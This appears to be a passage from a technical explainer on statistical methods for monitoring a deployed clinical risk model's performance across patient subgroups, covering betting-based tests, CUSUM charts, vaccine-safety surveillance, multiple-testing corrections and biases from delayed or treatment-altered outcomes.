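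A simpler adaptive method is to divide the starting wealth equally among many bettors, each of whom assumes a different miss rate between 0 and 1. Those who assume roughly the right rate come to hold most of the money. For group B, the bettors' total wealth after a typical healthy year is about 0.05, and detecting a rise in the miss rate to 0.40 then takes about 165 positives. The method also works for faults of unexpected size, whereas the bettor who always stakes a quarter loses money over time at a miss rate of 0.25. But if the fault is present from the start and the miss rate is exactly 0.40, the many bettors together need about 45 positives to detect it, compared with 29 for the bettor who always stakes a quarter.

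With adaptive bets, the delay in detecting a fault still grows with the length of the healthy period before it. Chugg and colleagues state that detecting a later fault takes no more data than detecting an early one, up to a constant factor. But when the healthy period is long, their proof guarantees detection only after a further period of the same length.

**Restarts.** A different remedy is to send in a new bettor, with a fresh wealth of 1, at every positive. Whenever the fault begins, someone starts betting at that moment without any past losses. The monitor adds up everyone's wealth, which takes one line of arithmetic:

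new total = multiplier × (old total + 1)

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general theory of such totals. An e-detector is a statistic whose average value, at any time the hospital might stop, is at most the average number of observations up to then. The total above qualifies because each observation adds one unit of new money and the bets are fair. At an alarm the total is at least 1/α, so the average number of observations before a false alarm is also at least 1/α. With a limit of 360, group B would have at most one false alarm a year on average.

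The CUSUM uses the wealth of the richest bettor instead of the total. Shin and colleagues recommend the total when the limit must come from this formula, because it never fires later than the CUSUM at the same limit and has the same guarantee. For group B, the average run length would be between 360 and 722 positives with the total, compared with about 5,800 for the CUSUM at that limit. If the hospital can simulate the healthy model reliably, it can tune a CUSUM to the run length it wants and has less reason to use the total.

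E-detectors are most useful when such a simulation isn't possible. Shin and colleagues applied one to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much from season to season for a standard model. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or below to above +1. Set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector fired in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

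Restarting the test gives up the lifetime guarantee, because each restart adds new money and a false alarm will eventually happen. Shin and colleagues describe a compromise in which successive bettors share a single unit of starting wealth. Their total wealth still gives an anytime-valid test with a limit of 20, but later bettors start with less, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the fault.

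The table compares the methods for group B when the miss rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The delays are approximate and measured in positives, which arrive at a rate of 30 a month. In the third row, the bettor who starts at positive number *j* gets 1/[*j*(*j* + 1)] of the money.

| Method | Guarantee | Fault from the start | Fault after 1 year | Fault after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stake a quarter | 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 29 | 343 | 1,600 |
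| Spread bets over all miss rates | 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 45 | 165 | 350 |
| Restarts sharing one unit of wealth | 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 35 | 140 | 170 |
| Restarts with one unit each, limit 360 | at most one false alarm a year on average | up to 50 | up to 50 | up to 50 |

### A lifetime probability or an average run length

A limit on the lifetime chance of a false alarm suits people who will act on an alarm once and for whom a mistake would be serious. A regulator that might withdraw a model, or an outside auditor who might publicly accuse a company of discrimination, can say that the chance of a false alarm was at most 5%. They also tend to ask whether the model is unfair now, so any fault is usually present from the start of their data, and anytime-valid tests detect such faults quickly.

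In a hospital that runs a model for years, however, faults can begin at any time, and an alarm may lead only to a review of some records. With restarts that share one unit of wealth, a fault that begins after a year would go undetected for about 140 positives, and the model would miss about 28 extra patients. With full restarts, it would miss at most 10 extra patients. Unless each review is very expensive, it is reasonable to accept one false alarm a year to miss fewer patients, so an average run length is the better basis for routine monitoring.

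The hospital can use both an anytime-valid test, starting on the day of release, to check whether the model served group B badly from the beginning, and a CUSUM or e-detector to watch for later decline. The lifetime guarantee applies to each test separately, so if the hospital starts a new 5% test every time it updates the model, it should expect up to one false alarm for every twenty versions.

### Lessons from vaccine safety

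The longest practical experience with tests of this kind comes from vaccine safety. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organisations, has analysed new vaccines in near real time since 2005, usually every week.

Its researchers first used a likelihood-ratio test with a fixed alternative, like the bettor who always stakes a quarter. Robert Davis (2013) recalls in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that, for one new childhood vaccine, the result depended on whether they tested for a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. If the true increase is 20%, a test against a doubling will tend to favour "no increase", because 20% is closer to zero than to 100%. The researchers had little basis for choosing between the two figures.

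The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff then developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which uses whichever increase in risk fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the statistic for *c* observed events when μ were expected:

(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

It counts as zero unless *c* exceeds μ. The limit of 20 no longer applies, because bets must be placed before seeing the data and the best-fitting risk is chosen afterwards. The organisation therefore decides in advance how long surveillance will last, measured in expected events, and calculates an exact limit for that length. Longer surveillance needs a higher limit. With a 5% false alarm rate, the limit is 3.47 for 10 expected events and 3.95 for 100.

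For group B, an event is a missed positive. A surveillance period of about 13 months would have 80 expected misses and a limit of 3.91. If the miss rate doubles from the first day, the statistic reaches the limit after roughly 51 positives, with about 20 misses observed and 10 expected. The formula assumes rare events, so it is somewhat cautious for a miss rate of 20%. The 5% guarantee covers only those 13 months, after which the hospital has to start a new test.

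Unless a signal requires **a minimum number of events**, MaxSPRT can signal after a single event if it happens early enough. With surveillance planned for 20 expected events, one event is enough if fewer than about 0.01 were expected by then. Kulldorff and Silva calculated the effect of requiring a minimum, with the limit lowered to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. The table shows their results for a true doubling of risk.

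| Minimum events | Limit | Chance of detection | Average time to signal (expected events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.63 | 92.1% | 6.96 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 93.6% | 6.62 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 94.8% | 6.57 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 95.7% | 6.96 |

Requiring a minimum of three or six events before a signal makes the test more powerful and faster, because one or two early events no longer use up part of the false alarm allowance. However, it can delay the detection of very large faults. At ten times the normal risk, requiring six events roughly doubles the average time to a signal. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum between three and six. For group B, a minimum of six misses would lower the limit to 3.46 and the delay to about 45 positives.

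Silva and Kulldorff conclude in a companion article that an organisation should still test whenever new data arrive, without deliberately waiting for more. However, *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that these methods assume that records already tested will not change, an assumption that late or corrected outcomes can break (a later section returns to this).

Trials on past data have gone well. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on the records of about eight million insured people, in which MaxSPRT found the known harms of four out of five drugs and gave no signal for two negative controls. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) replayed monthly data on more than 43 million people. Their test allowed for a tolerated increase in risk and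 required at least two cases before signalling. It signalled for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in April 2021 and for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, that September, both before the Korean authorities acted. It gave no signal for a bowel condition with no known link to vaccines. But the researchers already knew which harms were real when they chose what to test.

Results from live surveillance are less encouraging. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of the Datalink, which covered 9.2 million people a year. The Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each and produced ten signals, nine of which proved spurious. The real signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and it led to a change in national policy. Davis reports that young children who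 received this vaccine had about twice the risk of seizures of those who got the same protection in two separate injections.

Chance explains only a small part of this. Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests, which would produce one or two false signals on average at the usual 5% level. Yih and colleagues also blame imprecise background rates, changes over time in diagnosis or coding, unsuitable comparison groups and errors in the records. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) describe an early signal of a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a shingles vaccine. The signal did not persist as surveillance continued, and they suggest that early recipients may be at higher risk than later ones.

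A hospital that monitors group B faces most of the same problems, and a stricter α protects little against them. Lowering α from 5% to 1% would have prevented perhaps one of the Datalink's nine spurious signals, while checks of the coding, the baseline and the comparison group could have caught several of the others.

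## Sharing false alarms among many subgroups

The Vaccine Safety Datalink ran 25 to 35 tests, enough for chance alone to produce one or two false signals. A hospital that watches many subgroups has the same problem. If it tests ten subgroups, each with an independent 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With three measures per group there are 30 tests, and the chance rises to as much as 79%, though it will usually be lower because measures calculated from the same patients tend to move together. With control charts, the false alarm rates add up, so thirty charts that each average one false alarm a year produce about thirty a year in total.

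The count grows even faster if the hospital compares every pair of groups, since ten groups make 45 pairs. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for analysing model performance by subgroup, warns that correcting for so many tests can hide differences that matter. Comparing each group with all other patients needs only ten tests.

Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) describe in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* how England's hospital regulator dealt with over 200,000 indicators of excess mortality at once. In a smaller example, they charted changes in the rate of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, at 168 hospital trusts to look for unusual ones. Sixteen trusts fell outside limits that should contain 95% of them, but chance alone would put about eight there. About half of the sixteen may therefore have been false alarms, and nobody could tell from the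 chart which ones they were.

### Dividing the allowance

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the k groups. With ten groups, each gets 0.5%, so the limit on each group's wealth rises from 1/α to k/α, or from 20 to 200. The overall chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%, even if the groups overlap, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the groups' separate chances.

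The higher limit delays detection less than its size suggests, because wealth grows exponentially while a fault lasts. In group B, a rise in the miss rate from 0.20 to 0.40 adds 0.105 to log wealth per positive. Getting from 20 to 200 therefore takes ln 10 / 0.105 = 22 more positives, or about three weeks. Going from ten groups to a hundred would add three more weeks. False alarms can be shared among control charts in the same way. If the hospital wants one false alarm a year in total from ten charts, each chart is allowed one every ten years, and its limit *h* rises by ln 10, or 2.3.

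The shares don't have to be equal. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives a rule in which each possible fault has its own limit, set by a weight that the organisation chooses in advance. If the hospital has reason to worry about group B, it could give that group half of the 5% and divide the rest equally among the other nine. Group B's limit would fall from 200 to 40, so detecting a fault there would take 15 fewer positives. The other groups' limits would rise to 360, so detecting a fault in any of them would take about six more.

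### When several groups may be at fault

The Bonferroni limit limits the chance of even one false alarm. If each alarm leads only to a review of one group's records, the hospital may care more about how many of the reviews are pointless. The false discovery rate measures this as the expected share of flagged groups that have nothing wrong with them.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, control false alarms across groups by ranking the groups by wealth. With k groups, the monitor flags the top *r*, where *r* is the largest number for which each of those groups has a wealth of at least k/(αr). With ten groups and α at 5%, a single group needs 200, two groups need 100 each and five groups need 40 each. If the five highest wealths are 150, 90, 70, 60 and 45, this rule flags all five groups, while the Bonferroni threshold of 200 flags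 none.

The guarantee applies whenever the hospital chooses to look, as long as the wealth comes from bets without full restarts. Dandapanthula and Ramdas proved that the guarantee fails for any monitor with a finite average run length. Such a monitor will eventually raise an alarm even if every group is fine, and all the groups it names will then be false discoveries. They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. For example, to keep the false discovery rate below 5% over at most 400 observations per group, the hospital would replace α with 0.05/400.

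Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the ranking rule on 100 simulated data streams. When half the streams changed, it took an average of 77 observations per stream to flag 80% of the changed streams, compared with 112 for the Bonferroni limit. When only ten changed, the figures were 85 and 104. Both rules raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs without any change. Charts with no correction for the number of streams were faster (61 to 68 observations) but raised a false alarm in 97% of those runs. Another rule was designed for reports on fixed dates. When they instead stopped at its first alarm, it wrongly flagged a stream in 91% of runs without any change. A hospital that reads a quarterly report therefore needs a different limit from one that acts on the first alarm.

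Practitioners have sometimes used methods before the theory behind them was complete. *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* applied a false discovery rule to CUSUM charts for hundreds of implant components in the UK, but describes part of the rule as a heuristic that still needs testing by simulation.

The ranking rule also makes it easier to flag a group when others have failed. Once five groups have clearly failed, a sixth needs a wealth of only 33 to be flagged. This is acceptable when a flag leads to a review of records, but an auditor who intends to accuse a company of failing a particular group should use the Bonferroni limit.

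### Combining the groups' evidence

Both rules test each group on its own wealth. If the model has become slightly worse for everyone, it may take a long time for any group to reach its limit, even though the combined evidence is strong. Bharti and colleagues studied how to combine evidence across groups. Their null hypothesis is that the model works as intended in all *k* groups, so an alarm means that it fails in at least one.

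They gave each group its own bettor, using the Online Newton Step, and compared four ways of merging the results:

- maximum: fire when the largest wealth reaches k/α, which is the Bonferroni test;
- average: fire when the average wealth reaches 1/α;
- product: multiply the wealths together and fire when the result reaches 1/α;
- balanced: add half the average to half the product, and fire when the sum reaches 1/α.

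Two made-up cases for ten groups, with α at 5%, show how they differ.

| Test | Limit | One group at 300, nine at 0.5 | All ten groups at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 200 | 300, fires | 1.5, no alarm |
| Average | 20 | 30, fires | 1.5, no alarm |
| Product | 20 | 0.6, no alarm | 58, fires |
| Balanced | 20 | 16, no alarm yet | 30, fires |

The product combines ten weak pieces of evidence into a strong one. But healthy groups usually lose a little wealth, and the product compounds those losses, so nine healthy groups can cancel out the evidence of one serious failure. The balanced test's wealth is always at least half the larger of the average and the product. In group B, making up a factor of two takes about seven more positives.

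Bharti and colleagues proved upper bounds on the expected time to an alarm. For the maximum, the bound is proportional to

(1/Δ²) × ln[k/(αΔ²)]

where Δ is the largest deviation in any group. It grows with the number of groups, and evidence from the other groups doesn't reduce it. For the product, let S be the sum of the squared deviations over all groups. The bound is then proportional to

(1/S) ln(1/α) + (k/S) ln(k/S) + (k/S²) ln(k/S²)

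The next table gives the terms that dominate when *k* is large and α is small.

| Test | One group affected | All *k* groups affected |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

If every group deviates by Δ, the middle term of the full bound becomes (1/Δ²) ln(1/Δ²), which doesn't shrink as groups are added. So despite the factor 1/k, the bound doesn't support the conclusion that a hundred groups would reveal a general fault a hundred times faster than one. With 250 groups, a deviation of 0.1 and α at 1%, the middle term is about 460 and the term in the table is about 2, before constant factors.

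The experiments still show a clear advantage for the balanced test. Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams 1,000 times, with a deviation of 0.1 in some of them and α at 1%. When only a few streams deviated (the paper gives the share as both 1% and 5%), the maximum, average and balanced tests behaved almost identically, while the product test had not fired after 1,000 steps. With 30% deviating, all four fired after roughly 140 to 200 steps. With 75%, the product and balanced tests fired within about 50 steps, well before the maximum and average tests.

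They also tested ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten groups defined by type of scan and part of the body. Its average prediction differed from the true rate by at least 5 percentage points in eight of the ten groups, and the product and balanced tests detected this fastest. After they corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, the maximum and average tests were fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

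### How well this fits a hospital

The theory assumes one observation from every group at each step. In the running example, group A has 400 positives a month and group B has 30. If the hospital waited for a positive from each group before every step, it would take only 30 steps a month and waste most of group A's data. Instead, it can update each group's wealth whenever one of that group's positives arrives. The average of the wealths is still a fair game, so the 5% guarantee still holds, but the formulas for the time to an alarm no longer apply. Bharti and colleagues mention other work in which each new observation belongs to just one group, as each patient does here, but that work gives no expected times either. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (2013) allows samples of different sizes at each step, for tests that give a separate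 result for each group.

Overlapping groups are a more serious problem for the product. If the hospital monitors women and people over 80, a woman over 80 counts in both groups. With the simple bet from the last section, a miss doubles each group's wealth and a catch multiplies it by 0.75, so a shared patient multiplies the product by 4 or by 0.5625. At the normal miss rate of 0.20, the average multiplier is 0.20 × 4 + 0.80 × 0.5625 = 1.25, so the product grows by an average of 25% per shared patient even though nothing is wrong. The balanced test also has this problem, but the average and the maximum do not.

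The alarm also doesn't identify the affected group. Dandapanthula and Ramdas found that detectors of this general kind usually fire sooner than those that identify the affected groups, especially when many groups change. This is because evidence about other groups can show that something is wrong somewhere, but not that group B in particular is affected.

For subgroup monitoring, the average seems the best choice. A fault that affects everyone will show up quickly in a chart of overall performance, which draws on 430 positives a month, so the subgroup monitor is mainly needed for faults in one or two groups. The average never fires later than the maximum, because if one group's wealth has reached 200, the average over ten groups is at least 20. The hospital can therefore run both without increasing the chance of a false alarm. It would start investigating when the average reaches 20, and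 name a group when that group's own wealth reaches 200.

### What "the same rule for everyone" can mean

Groups of different sizes can't have the same limit, the same frequency of false alarms and the same delay all at once, so dividing false alarms equally gives them different limits and delays. If the CUSUM from the section on control charts is guaranteed to average at most one false alarm a year, group B needs a limit of about 5.9 and finds a doubling of the miss rate in nearly two months. Group A has 4,800 positives a year, so under the same e^h guarantee it needs a limit of ln 4,800, or about 8.5. It finds the same fault after 81 positives, which takes six days.

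| Policy | Limit (A / B) | False alarms a year (A / B) | Delay (A / B) | Extra missed patients per fault (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 5.9 / 5.9 | up to 13 / up to 1 | 4 days / 8 weeks | 11 / 11 |
| Equal false-alarm intervals | 8.5 / 5.9 | up to 1 / up to 1 | 6 days / 8 weeks | 16 / 11 |
| Equal delays | 8.5 / 1.0 | up to 1 / about 19 | 6 days / 6 days | 16 / 1 |

The figures marked "up to" are guaranteed maximums. The true rates are about a sixteenth as high, so the contrast in the bottom row is larger than it appears.

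With equal limits, an alarm requires the same strength of evidence in every group, and about the same number of patients are harmed before it sounds. But a large group reaches any given limit by chance more often. *KAISEN* found a similar pattern when it applied one limit to several patient cohorts. The monitor missed faults only in cohorts that had almost no false alarms.

Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, recommend equal false-alarm intervals for comparing hospitals in Bavaria. They simulated 100,000 runs of a chart for a hospital of a given size, recorded the highest point of each run, and set the limit so that the chosen share of runs would exceed it within a year. Large hospitals got higher limits. For small hospitals, with about seven patients a year for a given measure, most charts raised no alarm within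 the year even when simulated performance was poor.

Hubig and colleagues consider this fair because a hospital should not face a greater risk of a wrongful alarm just for treating more patients. That argument is weaker for subgroups because an alarm about group B signals a possible fault in the model, not in the patients. Those patients need the monitor to detect problems quickly.

**Equal delays** would give them that, but would also cause a false alarm about every three weeks, and staff might soon stop taking alarms about group B seriously. The hospital could also equalise the delays by waiting eight weeks before acting on a fault in group A, but it would then miss about 150 more patients in that group without helping anyone in group B.

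### Deriving a limit from costs

An organisation can choose between these policies by putting a price on both kinds of error. Halme and Koivunen trace the idea to Albert Shiryaev, who in the 1960s looked for the rule that minimises a weighted sum of the chance of a false alarm and the expected delay. A simple version for one group needs these quantities:

- F, the cost of a false alarm;
- r, the number of positives per month;
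- λ, the number of faults per month;
- c, the harm per positive while a fault lasts;
- D, the average evidence per positive during a fault.

If false alarms are e^h positives apart, there are r·e^(−h) of them a month. Each fault lasts about h/D positives before the alarm. The expected cost per month is therefore

F·r·e^(−h) + λ·c·h/D

Raising *h* reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel, which means F·r·e^(−h) = λ·c/D, and so

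h = ln[F·r·D/(λ·c)]

The interval between false alarms is e^h/r months, which equals F·D/(λ·c) and does not depend on the group's size. Under these assumptions, the best policy therefore gives every group the same interval, which requires a higher limit for larger groups.

Suppose the hospital measures harm in missed patients. During a fault the miss rate is 0.40 instead of 0.20, so c is 0.2. If a fault occurs every five years, λ is 1/60, and D is 0.105 as before. If investigating a false alarm is as bad as missing one patient, F is 1 and the best interval between false alarms is about 31 months. The limits are then about 6.9 for group B and 9.4 for group A. The hospital can also start from the interval and calculate F. If it accepts one false alarm a year, it is treating a false alarm as 0.4 times as bad as a missed patient, and it can then decide whether it agrees with that weighting.

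This example uses rough approximations. The true average run length in group B is about sixteen times e^h. Correcting for this lowers the best limit by ln 16, or 2.8, but leaves the best interval at 31 months, so the hospital should choose the interval from the formula and find the limit by simulation. The formula also assumes that a fault does the same harm per patient every week. For faults whose effects compound, Halme and Koivunen describe a penalty that grows exponentially with the delay. The best chart is then a CUSUM that adds a small constant to the total at every observation.

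Several of the inputs could differ between groups. For example, the training data may include few patients like those in group B, so faults may be more common there. Doubling the fault rate λ halves the best interval. If the team can handle only a certain number of false alarms in total, this has the same effect as raising F for every group, which lengthens all the intervals by the same factor.

The hospital may also give more weight to harm in one group, perhaps because its members already receive worse care. If it triples the weight for group B, the best interval for that group falls from 31 months to about 10, and the limit falls by ln 3, or 1.1. The alarm then comes about ten positives sooner, so each fault leads to two fewer missed patients. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the weight, even a large weight shortens the delay only moderately. Reducing group B's delay to group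 A's six days would take a weight in the hundreds.

The result changes more if the harm doesn't depend on the number of patients. Someone might argue that a month of unequal treatment is equally wrong whether it affects 30 people or 400. If c is the harm per month of a fault, the best interval is F·r·D/(λ·c), which is proportional to the size of the group, so group B should have false alarms 13 times as often as group A. The choice between equal intervals and something closer to equal delays therefore depends largely on whether the organisation measures harm by the number of patients harmed or by how long it treats a group unequally.

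### Choosing the groups to watch

Each tenfold increase in the number of groups requires only about 22 more positives per group, so the correction is rarely a reason to leave a group out. The scarcity of positives is a greater obstacle. In the earlier example, each of the 2,592 subgroups gets about one positive every six months. Detecting a doubling of the miss rate with the Bonferroni limit would require about 100 positives in a subgroup, which would take 50 years to collect. Even without the correction, detection would take about 14 years.

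A short list fixed in advance avoids this but can omit a failing group, which is why Neher and Wolfson built their automatic search. At each step, the search tests whether the difference between predicted and observed risk varies with any recorded patient characteristic. It compares the result with 500 random reshufflings of the data, applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of characteristics, and splits the patients only if a difference remains. In simulations with no real differences, the search produced false findings at about the intended rate, but that rate applies to one analysis of one dataset. If the hospital ran a search with a 5% false-finding rate on new patients every month, it would again have a 46% chance of at least one false finding in a year.

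Other searches lack this protection. Ha's search for the worst subgroup always returns one, even if the model serves every group equally well, so the hospital should treat its output as a suggestion about where to look, not as an alarm. *meval* compares picking groups to test after seeing the results to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant. Dolin and colleagues suggest setting a minimum group size on clinical grounds before running such searches.

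*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a betting method for searching many subgroups without raising the limit for each one tried. An auditor picks a suspect subgroup and bets that the model will do badly on the next case from it, before seeing the result. The auditor can switch subgroups at any time, keeping the wealth from earlier bets. The test's hypothesis is that the model meets a set performance standard in every subgroup above a minimum size. If that is true, no betting strategy wins on average, so the limit stays at 20 however many subgroups the auditor tries. In experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. Like the average test, it doesn't have to identify the worst subgroup, and a pass means only that this auditor's strategy found nothing.

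The method is designed for audits in which the auditor chooses the cases. A hospital can't choose which patients arrive, but it can still follow the same order by searching its old records freely, writing down the suspect group, and then starting a test that counts only patients who arrive afterwards. If the search pointed to a group with five positives a month, a single 5% test would need about 29 new positives, or roughly six months, to confirm a doubling of the miss rate. With a group that small, the hospital should review the missed cases by hand in the meantime.

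## Missing, late and altered outcomes

The alarm rules described so far assume that the hospital soon learns what happened to every patient and knows which group each one belongs to. But outcomes can arrive late, stay unknown for some patients, or change because staff acted on the model's flag, and group membership may be an estimate. Most of these problems bias the measured figures, so collecting more data doesn't fix them.

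### Waiting for outcomes

Nobody can score a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over, so every detection delay grows by 30 days. With a 30-day outcome, the CUSUMs take about five weeks instead of six days to detect a doubled miss rate in group A, and about twelve weeks instead of eight in group B. During the extra 30 days, the model misses another 80 patients in group A and 6 in group B, and lowering the alarm limit can't shorten the wait for outcomes.

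The hospital could chart an earlier outcome, such as readmission within a week. If 40% of readmissions happen that early, the chart has only 40% as many positives, but each outcome is known after seven days. Detection then takes about three weeks in group A, which is faster than before, but 21 weeks in group B, which is much slower. Group B is smaller and has too little data for the earlier outcome to save time.

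The hospital should enter every patient's result in the chart on day 30, even if the patient is readmitted sooner. Staff can't confirm until then that a patient stayed out of hospital, so if the hospital entered readmissions immediately, every result in the first month would be a readmission and PPV would start at 100%. A fixed closing date also helps with corrections, since sequential tests assume that records already tested won't change. If coders often correct diagnoses weeks later, the closing date has to be later too, which adds to the delay.

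### People whose outcomes nobody checks

Some outcomes stay unknown because of the decision itself. A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a gap measured among accepted applicants leaves out any gap among rejected ones, and that a lending policy trained to reduce the measured gap can hide the true one. The medical equivalent is verification bias, where a test result influences whether the patient gets the definitive examination, such as a biopsy, that would show whether the test was right.

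When the hospital follows up fewer of a group's unflagged patients, it discovers fewer of the positives the model missed, so the model's measured sensitivity for that group is higher. Suppose the hospital checks the outcomes of everyone in group A and of flagged patients in group B, but of only half the unflagged patients in group B. The model catches 24 of group B's 30 positives, and the hospital discovers 3 of the 6 it missed, so measured sensitivity is 24/27, or 0.89. If true sensitivity then falls to 0.60, the model catches 18 and the hospital discovers 6 of the 12 it missed, so measured sensitivity is 0.75. Group A's sensitivity is 0.80, so the true gap is 20 points but the measured gap is only 5, and an alarm with a 10-point margin does not fire.

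Filling in unknown outcomes with predictions can amplify biases in the available data. A safer remedy is to examine a random sample of unflagged patients and count each one as several. But group B has 249 unflagged patients a month, and only 6 of them are positives. If the hospital examined 50, it would typically find one positive, which would count as five. The monthly estimate of missed positives would usually be 0, 5 or 10. It is right on average, but takes many months to become useful.

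### When successful treatment looks like a model fault

If staff act on a flag and the treatment works, the patient doesn't have the outcome and the record shows a false positive. The table shows what happens in group B when treatment averts half the outcomes among the 24 flagged positives.

| Group B, one month | Treatment has no effect | Treatment averts half |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives | 30 | 18 |
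| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| PPV | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The model is unchanged, but all three measures have got worse. The ratio used earlier to correct PPV for a change in the base rate doesn't help here, because it also falls, from 8 to 4.8.

When treatment works equally well in both groups, their measured sensitivities fall by the same amount and the gap stays at zero. But suppose staff respond to flags less often in group B, so that treatment averts only a quarter of the outcomes there. Measured sensitivity is then 0.75 in group B and 0.67 in group A. An alarm on the gap would make it look as if the model works less well for group A, when the problem is that group B gets worse care.

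Baselines from silent trials such as P-WIN's have a related weakness, because the flags in those trials can't affect treatment. If a hospital uses a sensitivity of 0.80 from such a trial as its baseline, it may measure only 0.67 once clinicians can act on the flags. The alarm may then fire because treatment prompted by the flags is preventing some of the outcomes the model predicted.

A hospital can test whether flags change outcomes by assigning them at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive how many people this takes. If the outcome rate is a without a flag and b with one, each arm needs about

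3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

people for a test at the 5% level. For the flagged patients in group B, with rates of 0.47 and 0.24, that is about 32 per arm. At that size, however, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test has roughly an even chance of detecting it. For 80% power the hospital would need about 65 per arm, or two and a half months of flagged patients. Withholding 65 flags would also leave about 15 patients with an outcome that treatment would have averted. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such experiments can be costly or ethically doubtful. Their formula at least shows when an experiment would be too small to be worth running.

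### Monitoring what would have happened without the treatment

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, studied how to monitor a model that influences treatment. Their example model predicts each patient's risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge, and the clinician decides whether to schedule the appointment. They want to know how accurate each prediction would be if every patient received the corresponding care. When clinicians schedule appointments mostly for high-risk patients, the observed PPV is too low, and the observed negative predictive value (NPV, the share of unflagged people who don't have the outcome) is too high.

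They compare three criteria for a model that is working as intended:

- PPV and NPV stay above set minimums for patients as a whole, under each treatment option;
- PPV and NPV stay above set minimums in each predefined subgroup;
- predicted risks are not more extreme than true risks, beyond a tolerance, in any subgroup.

For the second criterion, they run a CUSUM in each subgroup that corrects for treatment. To track PPV without follow-up, each flagged patient changes the total by

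minimum PPV − (1 / probability of no follow-up)

if the patient had no follow-up and was readmitted, and by the minimum PPV alone otherwise. Take a minimum of 0.45 and flagged patients in group B who each have a 25% chance of no follow-up. One who gets none and is readmitted stands for four such patients, so the total changes by 0.45 − 4 = −3.55. Every other flagged patient adds 0.45. If the true PPV without follow-up is 0.47, the average change is 0.45 − 0.25 × 0.47 × 4 = −0.02, and the chart stays low. If it falls to 0.30, the average change is +0.15 and the chart climbs. The alarm depends on the highest total across subgroups, treatment options and both kinds of prediction.

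This correction makes the PPV estimate less precise. Only about 13 of group B's 51 flagged patients a month would go without follow-up, so the standard error doubles from 0.07 to 0.14.

It also requires two conditions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, states them formally. Positivity means that every patient has some chance of receiving each option. Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the clinician's choice is unrelated to how the patient would fare under either option. Randomising the appointments ensures that both hold. Otherwise the hospital has to estimate the treatment probabilities in a preliminary phase after launch, and it can't verify the conditions. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model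 is accurate. The method allows the hospital to give less weight to subgroups where positivity fails, or to drop them, but then nobody is monitoring the model for those patients.

The third criterion doesn't need these weights. Each patient adds to a running total the amount by which the prediction for the treatment they received was too extreme, minus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.80 adds 0.78 if not readmitted and subtracts 0.22 if readmitted. The criterion doesn't require positivity, but it does require exchangeability if the hospital doesn't randomise treatment. The total is harder to interpret than PPV, and a small subgroup that the model never predicted well can also trigger the alarm.

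Feng and colleagues compared the criteria by simulation, using a model trained on 5,000 artificial patients. After patient 500, they moved the true risks towards 50%, so that the model became overconfident. The twelve settings varied the size of the shift (10 or 20 percentage points), whether it applied to patients with or without follow-up, and whether it affected everyone, a known subgroup of 40%, or a different 35% that didn't match any monitored subgroup. Each chart allowed a 2-point decline and had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. In the observational data, clinicians followed the model closely. By the study's formula, they chose follow-up 95% of the time when it would cut predicted risk by 50 points, compared with 73% in the randomised data.

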